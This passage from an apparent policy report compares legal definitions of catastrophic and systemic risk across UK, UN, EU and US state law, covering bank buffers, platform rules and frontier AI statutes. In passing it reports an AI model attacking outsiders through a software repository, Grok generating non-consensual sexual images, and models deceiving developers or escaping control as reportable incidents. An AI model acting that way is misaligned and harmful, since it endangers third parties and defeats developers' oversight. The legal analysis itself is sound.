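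### Britain's unofficial category for the worst emergencies

Each risk on the register has a lead department that must plan for it. For example, the health department leads on pandemics and the energy department on power failures. This puts specialists in charge, but it works less well when an emergency disrupts every department at once.

After the Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the UK's preparations, ministers gave the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, a larger role in what they call whole-system or catastrophic risks. According to an update on the Inquiry's recommendations (UK government, 2025), the Cabinet Office now leads on each of these risks jointly with the lead department. They have written a central plan for each risk, which sets out when the Cabinet Office would take charge of the response. Boards of officials review the preparations and can pass problems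 up to a committee of ministers.

This is a full risk category, because each risk in it gets its own plan and an additional responsible body. However, the test is whether an emergency would overwhelm ordinary government, not whether civilisation would recover. A week-long nationwide power cut would qualify. An asteroid impact would easily qualify too, but officials have to assess that risk before they can apply the test.

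The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, says that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. The central plans are internal, so outsiders cannot judge how good they are. Ministers rejected the Inquiry's proposal for a single UK-wide strategy for these emergencies. They thought it would be unwieldy, partly because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control many of the services involved.

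The Cabinet Office's new role is based on government doctrine, which ministers can change without asking Parliament. Ministers are now seeking views for a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main British law on emergencies. Parliament could use that review to make the central plans a legal requirement.

### The UN's list of escalating hazards

One argument for an international category is that national governments have little reason to count deaths abroad. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General called for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. Partly in response, UNDRR and the International Science Council published a report in 2023 that defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. This definition covers outcomes that American law leaves out. A global catastrophe is a disaster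 that governments and companies could not control even if they worked together, and it might kill at least a tenth of humanity.

The two organisations had catalogued 302 hazards, from floods to food poisoning. They asked experts which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. They ranked the hazards by how much the experts agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. For flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not.

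The ten hazards with the most agreement include pandemics, nuclear weapons, war, gases from large volcanic eruptions, harmful algal blooms and faults in everyday internet-connected devices. Asteroids are not among the ten, although the catalogue covered objects from space. The report added climate change and AI because respondents pointed out that they were missing from the catalogue.

The odd results come from the survey's method, which measured agreement rather than the probability of a disaster or the number of people it might kill. The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, but a handful of people could still put a hazard near the top. Algal blooms can poison seafood and kill fish over large areas, but the report describes the result as a major environmental crisis, which is much less severe than the end of civilisation. UNDRR does not present the list as complete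 and used it mainly to look for shared features.

The advice to governments is more useful than the ranking. UNDRR argues that official assessments prioritise likely and frequent events, and that governments should pay more attention to how a disaster could grow and look for "circuit-breaker" actions that would slow or stop it. An example could be an agreement to keep exporting grain after a bad harvest. The report is a briefing note, and no government has to follow it.

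The UN has traditionally dealt with such threats one at a time and given some far more attention than others. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2020 study in which Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library for terms related to existential threats. Nuclear war accounted for 69% of the explicit mentions, while AI, engineered organisms and supervolcanoes received little or no attention. Boyd and Wilson wanted a UN body for each major threat and another to coordinate them. Their search predates the recent advances in AI, and the UN now discusses AI much more.

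In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the *Pact for the Future*, which came closer to creating a shared procedure. It asked the Secretary-General to develop rules for temporary "emergency platforms" that would bring governments, UN agencies and others together after a complex global shock. The shock would have to severely disrupt many countries and several sectors, but it could have any cause. Because the platforms would begin work only after a shock, they could help to organise food supplies but would not prevent the disaster. The Pact is a political agreement and is not legally binding.

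### Reach and power

The British arrangements need two rows in a comparison, because the register and the whole-system category work differently.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Duty | Responsible body | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | Possible serious harm to civilisation or critical infrastructure | Assess the threats every ten years; plan for civilians' basic needs | Secretary of Homeland Security, with the head of FEMA | One late assessment; unclear whether the annexes exist |
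| UK register | A plausible emergency with national impact in the next two to five years | Assess the risk and plan for it | A lead department for each risk | A 2026 edition with 95 risks |
| UK whole-system category | An emergency too broad for one department | Write a central plan and review preparations | Cabinet Office and lead department | Internal plans; a large pandemic exercise |
| UN report of 2023 | Experts agree that a hazard could escalate | None | None | A list of ten hazards, plus climate change and AI |

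The American category is the broadest, covering even very unlikely threats and harm anywhere in the world. The British whole-system category covers fewer threats but gives officials more to do. A pandemic board that meets regularly can notice that a stockpile has run down, but a report every ten years is too infrequent for that. This difference probably comes more from recent experience than from the definitions, because Britain strengthened its system after a disaster that killed many of its people.

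A law can also keep a duty in place when a new government has other priorities. The American requirement for another assessment in 2033 will stand unless Congress repeals it, while a British minister could abolish the risk boards next year. But the Act did not stop FEMA from losing thousands of staff or dropping its strategic plan. A stronger system would need a legal duty, a body with enough staff to carry it out, and shorter deadlines for threats that change quickly.

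The two systems could be combined without many new institutions or procedures. A government could keep its ordinary register for floods and rail accidents, and extend the scale upwards for the few risks that might kill millions. For those risks, it could drop the minimum probability and count deaths abroad. Each would then have a lead department, a central plan and a regular review. The plan for asteroids would cost little, since it might consist mainly of supporting telescopes and agreeing whom to warn. The companies and laboratories that create some of the risks would have no new duties unless other laws imposed them.

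## Systemic and catastrophic risk as legal tests for banks, platforms and AI developers

The American and British arrangements for threats to civilisation mostly impose duties on officials. Laws for banks, large online platforms and AI developers impose duties on the companies themselves, based on "systemic" or "catastrophic" risk. Although none of these laws is mainly about the end of civilisation, they are useful precedents because their drafters had to turn a vague word into a test that companies can apply and courts can enforce.

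### Banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was safe by itself. They have since added macroprudential rules for the whole financial system. EU law defines systemic risk in finance as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares this definition with those in the EU's newer laws on platforms and AI.

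The definition gives no figure for serious harm, so bank regulators rely on measurements. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores large banks on their size, their links to other firms, how hard their services would be to replace, their complexity and their business abroad. A bank whose average share across these measures is at least 1.3% of the total must hold extra capital, which is funding from the bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

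That requirement depends on the bank. The counter-cyclical capital buffer depends on the state of the economy, and works as follows:

1. The national regulator divides total lending to households and businesses by the country's yearly output and compares the ratio with its long-run trend. The difference is the credit gap.
2. An international formula suggests a buffer. It is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of the bank's assets at a gap of 10 points, with riskier assets counting for more.
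3. The regulator also considers other signs, such as house prices, then sets the rate. Banks normally have a year to meet an increase.
4. A bank that lends in several countries averages their rates, weighted by how much it lends in each.
5. When a crisis begins, the regulator can cut the rate immediately.

Between the two limits, the formula is:

suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%. A bank that falls short can keep operating but faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

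Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold capital worth 10% of them, plus a buffer of 2%. It holds exactly the required £12 billion, then loses £2 billion. If the regulator keeps the buffer in place, the remaining £10 billion supports only about £83 billion of assets, so the bank has a reason to cut its lending by a sixth. If the regulator cuts the buffer to zero, the bank can keep lending as before. One bank that cuts its lending does little harm, but if all banks do so at once, sound businesses fail and the banks lose even more.

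The Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer rate from 1% to zero in March 2020 and expected this to support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It is hard to tell how much the cut achieved, because the government was also guaranteeing many business loans.

Spain offers better evidence, because it introduced a similar rule in 2000. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) compared firms whose banks had built up different buffers. During the crisis, each extra percentage point of buffer gave a bank's customers about 9 percentage points more credit. But Spain still had a severe banking crisis, and the rule did little to restrain the boom because firms could switch to banks it affected less.

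*The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) covers 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Countries that used more of these policies had slower credit growth, especially in lending to households, though other differences between the countries could explain part of this correlation. The link was weaker during busts, and some borrowers seemed to turn to foreign lenders. Overall, buffers probably help banks keep lending in a crisis, but the evidence that they prevent crises is weaker.

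The formula can also mislead in a recession. Output falls, so the ratio of credit to output rises, and the formula may suggest a higher buffer just when banks need a lower one. Regulators therefore also use judgement. They can base it on decades of credit data from many countries, but nobody has a similar data series that rises before an engineered pandemic.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has no definition of systemic risk. Instead, it lists four kinds of risk that the largest online platforms and search engines must assess:

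- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing, including gender-based violence

These duties begin when a service has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Because the threshold is based on reach rather than danger, a recipe site with 50 million users would have to assess its systemic risks, while a forum where 100,000 people planned attacks would not.

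The companies must assess the risks every year and before they launch important new features, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the social network X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, for a misleading verification badge and a lack of openness about advertising and data, not for failing to reduce a systemic risk.

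In an emergency such as a war or a pandemic, the European Commission can also require these companies to check whether their services are making the threat worse, and to act if so. This is the closest the DSA comes to a rule for catastrophes, but it covers only what platforms contribute to them.

Critics say that a list without a definition leaves too much open, and Hacker and colleagues describe several of their objections. One is that the DSA does not make clear which system companies should assess. It could be the whole platform, the software that recommends posts, the software that delivers advertising, or a wider network of digital services. Another objection is that lawyers, engineers and social scientists may each identify different risks, with no agreed way to choose between them.

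The DSA's list shows companies which risks to look for, and regulators can apply it without first settling what "systemic" means. Hacker and colleagues prefer the list to the definition in the EU's later AI Act. But the list takes the term far from its earlier meanings, because a platform can pose a systemic risk under the DSA even if nothing stops working.

### AI models in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues divide the definition into three parts. First, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on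 the model.

A company cannot easily tell whether its model meets this definition, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

The threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The Act requires the Commission to change the number when technology makes this necessary. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

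Developers of these models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this, and companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers.

The code lists four systemic risks that need particular attention: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. During the negotiations, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention for harms such as discrimination. The final code is closer to what the first group wanted, although companies must also consider other risks when they decide what to assess.

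Loss of control and biological weapons are also among the main ways AI might threaten civilisation. The code's list of characteristics that can make a risk worse includes speed, compounding effects and harm that is difficult to reverse. The code therefore comes closer to a category for threats to civilisation than the Act's definition does. But it sets no minimum number of deaths, and companies do not have to sign it.

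The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a severe threat, withdrawal is more important than fines because it can stop the danger before anyone is hurt, though it works less well if people have already downloaded the model.

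The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those discussions fail. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The unit has to examine tens of models from some of the world's richest companies.

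Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models used only inside a company. This matters because a model could escape its developer's control, or an employee could misuse it, before any customer had access.

### The 2026 amendment and its critics

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. It also gave the Commission authority over AI built into very large platforms and search engines. For these systems, officials start with the risk assessment and audit that the company already prepares under the Digital Services Act, though the AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

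This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a platform's assessment may miss a danger that arises only when the AI model and the platform work together. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI system that produced sexual images of people without their consent. The images then spread on X. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess the model and the platform together, because a check of the model alone would miss how far the images could spread, and a check of the platform alone might miss how easily the model could make more.

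Less advanced models can produce such images too, which illustrates their main objection to the AI Act's definition. If a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, serious harm from an older one may not count. They consider three ways to read the requirement and conclude that a risk qualifies if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models. Help with making a biological weapon would pass this test if newer models gave attackers much more of it than older ones. False answers might fail the test, even though they can mislead millions of people, because newer models tend to give fewer of them.

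The amendment instead banned AI systems designed to make sexual images without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies regardless of how advanced the model is. Lawmakers can therefore fill a gap with a specific rule without changing the definition of systemic risk.

The definition and the computing threshold can also give different results. As new models appear, an older one may stop meeting the definition because it is no longer among the most advanced, although it is as dangerous as before. It still exceeds the fixed threshold, as do more new models every year. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the law could define systemic risk without mentioning the most advanced models, then state openly that the strictest duties apply only above a certain amount of computing or company size.

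They also interpret the Act to mean that an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose a systemic risk. That is logical, but regulators should be cautious about exempting a model on those grounds, because they would need the evaluations the Act requires to find out whether its safeguards were that good.

Their objection to requiring an impact on the EU market matters less for threats to civilisation. That requirement could exclude some forms of discrimination, because their economic effects are hard to show, but any disaster that endangered civilisation would also damage the market.

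Hacker and colleagues would instead judge a risk by its scale, the harm it does to groups and institutions, whether people can undo the damage, and how it spreads through complex links. In their analysis, widespread discrimination, false information and AI's environmental damage can all qualify. All three may justify regulation, but a category this broad would do little to single out threats to civilisation.

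A more useful part of their proposal concerns several models failing together. If many banks or hospitals rely on models trained on similar data, the models may make the same mistake at the same time, even though each looks acceptable in its own evaluation. Bank regulators look at total credit as well as individual banks, but the AI Act's threshold applies to one model at a time, with no equivalent measure for the whole industry.

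### AI developers in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on "catastrophic risk" from AI, and all three use almost the same definition. It appears in the copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a developer's model will contribute materially to either of these results in a single incident:

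- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

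The laws exclude harm from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, but a developer cannot use this exception just because a rival's AI model gives out the same information. On this point the state laws are stricter than the AI Act as Hacker and colleagues interpret it, because a danger counts even if older models also pose it.

These laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

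These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessment of models used inside the company. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report serious dangers.

The laws differ mainly in reporting and verification. California's has applied since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. It puts an office in the state's financial regulator in charge and requires large developers to register and share the cost of supervision. Illinois also requires registration from 2027 and reports within 72 hours, but developers need not publish a framework until 2028.

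Illinois is the only one of the three to require annual independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The audits also begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have access to the documents it needs. The developer must publish the report with sensitive details removed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these audits with those under the DSA and describes a move from trusting companies' own accounts to checking them.

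The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, not whether the model is safe enough. Unlike British rules for chemical plants, the laws do not set a maximum acceptable risk, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. It could also weaken the framework later if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion.

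New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and the amendment that cut the fines in March 2026. California also chose a weaker law than the bill its legislature first passed, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes the successor bill as much narrower and "very light-touch".

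### Fifty victims or two billion

Under the state laws, an incident counts as catastrophic at a scale that other regulators treat as a serious accident. The table compares that scale with levels used elsewhere in risk regulation and research.

| Level | People | Multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 1 |
| HSE's limit for a single industrial accident | 50 or more killed | 1 |
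| Top class in Britain's risk register | More than 1,000 killed | 20 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe | 10 million killed | 200,000 |
| A tenth of humanity | 800 million killed | 16 million |
| Pamlin and Armstrong's threshold for a disaster that could lead to permanent collapse or extinction | 2 billion victims | 40 million |

Pamlin and Armstrong suggested the last figure in 2015 as the scale of a disaster that could start a slide towards permanent collapse or extinction. The gap between it and the state threshold is even wider than the table shows, because 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough under the state laws.

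A low threshold is useful if smaller incidents give warning of larger ones. How much warning they give depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose that a disaster with two billion victims would happen once in a million years, and that frequency falls with size along an F–N curve. With a slope of 1, an incident with more than 50 victims would happen about 40 times a year, and regulators would have plenty to learn from. With a slope of 0.5, it would happen only about once in 160 years, so a catastrophe could easily happen before regulators had any smaller incidents to learn from.

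The better argument for a low threshold is that companies can test for it. Nobody can show that a model is capable of causing two billion deaths, but specialists can check whether it gives expert help with a dangerous germ. An attack that used such help might stop at 50 victims or start a pandemic, depending on the germ and the response to the attack. These laws are connected to threats to civilisation more by the three ways of causing harm than by the threshold.

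The low threshold also places little burden on companies, because they don't have to prove a model is safe before they release it. A high threshold would be easier to defend if the law banned every model that might contribute to 51 injuries. Computing power and revenue determine which companies have duties, and the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what those companies must examine.

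The laws give poor early warning, however, because they set a much later trigger for reporting incidents. The theft of a frontier model, or a developer's loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

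Claude Mythos 5's attack through a public software repository would probably not have qualified. No injuries were reported, no damage close to $1 billion was reported, and the model was attacking outsiders rather than deceiving its developer. Requiring reports of stolen models and serious loss of control, even when nobody is hurt, would improve early warning more than changing the threshold of 50 people.

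The low threshold may also dilute the category. A developer could treat a chemical attack with 60 victims and an engineered pandemic as the same kind of risk and apply the same safeguards to both. The laws allow frameworks to set several levels of danger but do not require it. Lawmakers could keep the threshold at 50 victims and demand stricter safeguards for dangers that can keep spreading, such as contagious germs or software that copies itself.

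Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that have duties, and recommend updates. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The computing threshold may therefore change as the technology does, but the figure of 50 will stay the same unless the legislature changes it.

The laws also leave out harm that builds up over many incidents. If a model helped criminals injure one person in each of 10,000 attacks, no single attack would reach the threshold. A fall in share prices also does not count as damage to property, so a model that set off a financial panic might create a systemic risk that the laws would not classify as catastrophic.

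### The legal tests compared

All these laws use something that officials can measure to decide which companies have duties, but the measures and penalties differ greatly.

| Law | Legal test | Companies with the main duties | Main duties | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital rules | Disruption that could seriously harm the economy | Banks, with extra requirements for the largest and most connected | Hold more capital, with a buffer that rises in booms | Limits on dividends and bonuses |
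| EU Digital Services Act | Four listed kinds of risk, without a definition | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Assess and reduce risks; pay for audits | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | A risk specific to the most advanced models that affects the EU market and can spread widely | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
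| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework; register; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
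| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York, plus annual audits; framework and audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

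## The case against a separate category, and the alternatives

Existing laws apply "systemic" and "catastrophic" to dangers as different as election interference and an incident with 51 injuries. A category for threats to civilisation could become just as broad. Critics also fear that it would write one group's values into law or give governments an excuse to take extreme powers. Some would rather improve ordinary regulation than create the category.

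### When everything is existential

Adam Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that people use the word "existential" too casually. He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. Some critics of social media, for example, call it an existential threat because they think it undermines society. Thierer calls this threat inflation, meaning more alarm about a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify. If every new technology is called an existential risk, the term no longer distinguishes greater dangers from lesser ones, and people may stop listening to warnings about the few that deserve it. Thierer would reserve the word for threats to humanity's survival.

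Specialists sometimes use these terms loosely too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 article in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" for the same thing.

The best reply is that a legal category can have an entry test. A social media company that fell outside the test would have no special duties, however alarming its critics' language. But the existing tests exclude too little. Under the American Act of 2022, destruction of critical infrastructure is enough to make something a "threat". The state AI laws set a clear threshold, but it is only 50 victims. The UN's survey of experts included algal blooms.

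Researchers' definitions can have similar gaps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, with severe disruption to the world's social and political order as an alternative. A financial crisis might cause such disruption without killing anyone directly.

Even a detailed test leaves room for disagreement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one AI developer's test, which a risk must pass in four ways:

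- There is a plausible route to the harm, which the company can simulate.
- The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools.
- Its effects would be immediate, or nobody could stop them once it had happened.

OpenAI and the other developer use very similar criteria, but only OpenAI tracks AI that can do AI research. The evaluation criticises the other developer for not explaining which criterion the risks it leaves out fail to meet. A written test therefore also needs a rule requiring reasons for each decision to include or exclude a risk.

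Thierer's objection is convincing against the present categories, but lawmakers could write a stricter one. If a risk qualified only when it could credibly kill a tenth of humanity, social media, blackouts and algal blooms would be excluded. Agencies and campaigners would still press to widen the category, because they would want any money that came with the label. The body that decides which risks qualify should therefore not receive that money.

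### Whose idea of catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the values behind the best-known definitions of existential risk. Bostrom's definition covers extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp trace such definitions to three beliefs. Transhumanists value the chance for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarians think the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

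These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In Bostrom's fuller account, a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology is an existential catastrophe. A world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore be in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, though they acknowledge that surveys of the general public are scarce.

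Counting lost future lives can also outweigh every other concern. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate by Matheny that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. By that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp also worry about who makes these judgements. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of its funding. The researchers' ideas have already reached the British government and the UN Secretary-General.

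As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp would separate four subjects that the usual definitions combine:

| Subject | What researchers would study | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | Whether human extinction would be bad, and why | Mainly philosophy |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future | Mainly philosophy |
| Catastrophic risk | What causes global catastrophes and how likely they are | Mainly science |
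| Extinction risk | What makes human extinction more likely, including lesser catastrophes | Mainly science |

Scientists could then study how a virus might kill a tenth of humanity without having to agree on what humanity ought to achieve. The separation would also prevent some confusion. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although his definition also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

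The separation helps research, but a law cannot avoid ethics altogether, because lawmakers have to choose which outcomes to prevent. They can at least make that choice openly and without relying on lost future value, as the American Act already does by referring to extinction and harm to civilisation. On this point, Cremer and Kemp's criticism applies more to academic definitions than to existing law.

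A definition based only on extinction has its own drawbacks. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists three outcomes that it would miss. A war or pandemic might leave a small population that never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian government might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also notes that philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. Some give less weight to the loss of people who would never be born, and some think other species would be better off without humans.

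Counting deaths would cover more outcomes, but not all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and concludes that deaths alone cannot measure how severe they are.

Adding collapse to the definition brings back some disagreement about values. Cremer and Kemp ask why people who care most about freedom or equality should regard a future without industry as a disaster. This disagreement matters less in practice, because hunting and gathering could feed only a small fraction of 8 billion people, and a sudden return to it would kill enough people to meet any reasonable threshold.

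A permanent dictatorship is a more serious omission, but there are good reasons to leave it to constitutions, courts and elections. Nobody could know at the time that a dictatorship would be permanent. Governments would also have to enforce the law, and one of them might be led by the would-be dictator.

Cremer and Kemp have another objection, which doesn't depend on values. They think nobody understands societies well enough to tell which catastrophes humanity would recover from. They would rather ask how much a given process adds to the overall danger. Their objection is a strong argument against any test that requires proof that civilisation could not recover. A threshold of deaths avoids that problem, though officials would still have to judge how many people a future disaster might kill.

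Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine proposed policies before a wider group of citizens approves them. They cite theoretical work by Hong and Page in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups whose members are more able individually but similar to one another. They also point to assemblies on climate change that recommended far-reaching measures. An assembly would be too slow to manage an outbreak, and one country's citizens can't speak for the world. But it could help decide in advance how many deaths should trigger the category and which rights a government may never suspend.

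### Extreme stakes and extreme powers

Rights need this protection because the survival of humanity is a powerful argument for almost anything. People can answer an ordinary appeal to security by saying that freedom matters too. Schmelzle (2020), in *Menschheit als Argument* ("Humanity as an argument"), explains that this reply is weaker when humanity itself seems to be in danger, because people must exist to pursue any other value. A government can then dismiss its critics and demand wider powers, whether or not the threat is real. Citizens may also use the argument against governments, to reject institutions that fail to protect them.

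One version of this danger, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex", is that governments use an emergency to strengthen their own authority. Just 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, the US adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to order a nuclear attack.

Cremer and Kemp are also concerned about proposals from researchers. Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials and AI systems can stop anyone who tries to build a devastating weapon. He proposes this for a hypothetical world in which such weapons are easy to make, but Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat would ignore that condition.

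There is some evidence that emergency powers do not save lives. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on what leaders could do after declaring an emergency, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media. After they allowed for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died in countries where leaders had more of these powers, the opposite of what they had expected. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

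The correlation does not prove that the powers caused the deaths. Countries that give their leaders such powers may have worse rescue services. Most of the disasters were also far smaller than a threat to civilisation, and a deadly virus might require restrictions that a flood does not. Still, the study does not support the assumption that a stronger executive will handle a disaster better.

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency because of Covid-19. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found in *This time is different?* that political incentives largely explained these decisions, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. In Serbia, the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet. Parliament therefore did not confirm the state of emergency, even though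 the constitution required it to.

Temporary powers can also become permanent. *Emergency by Design* traces how Britain and France made extraordinary counterterrorism powers part of ordinary law by treating terrorism as an endless existential threat.

This is a strong case against attaching special powers to the category, but a weaker one against the category itself. The American Act of 2022 requires officials to write reports and plans but gives them no new powers over citizens. Nine out of ten national constitutions already contain emergency provisions, so governments can claim extreme powers without a new category. Preparing may reduce the temptation to claim them, because a country with enough protective equipment and a tested plan has less reason to improvise.

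Lawmakers could go further and use the category to limit emergency powers, for example by requiring parliament's approval, a fixed end date and review by the courts. Narrow grounds for declaring an emergency might also help. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Among emergencies that followed domestic events, declarations were more likely to be unlawful where the constitution listed more grounds. But autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the rules, so careful wording offers the least protection to people living under autocracies, who need it most.

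Governments can also choose not to treat such threats as security matters. Kivimäki (2025), in *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, suggests "peacification" as an alternative. For a pandemic, this could mean putting doctors and public health officials in charge of planning, rather than the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### A regulator's view from 2014

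Fear creates problems for ordinary regulators as well. Kira Matus, then an assistant professor at the London School of Economics, discussed them in *Existential risk*, a 2014 article in LSE's magazine *Risk & Regulation*. The article gives existential risks four features:

- They threaten people's survival or their way of life.
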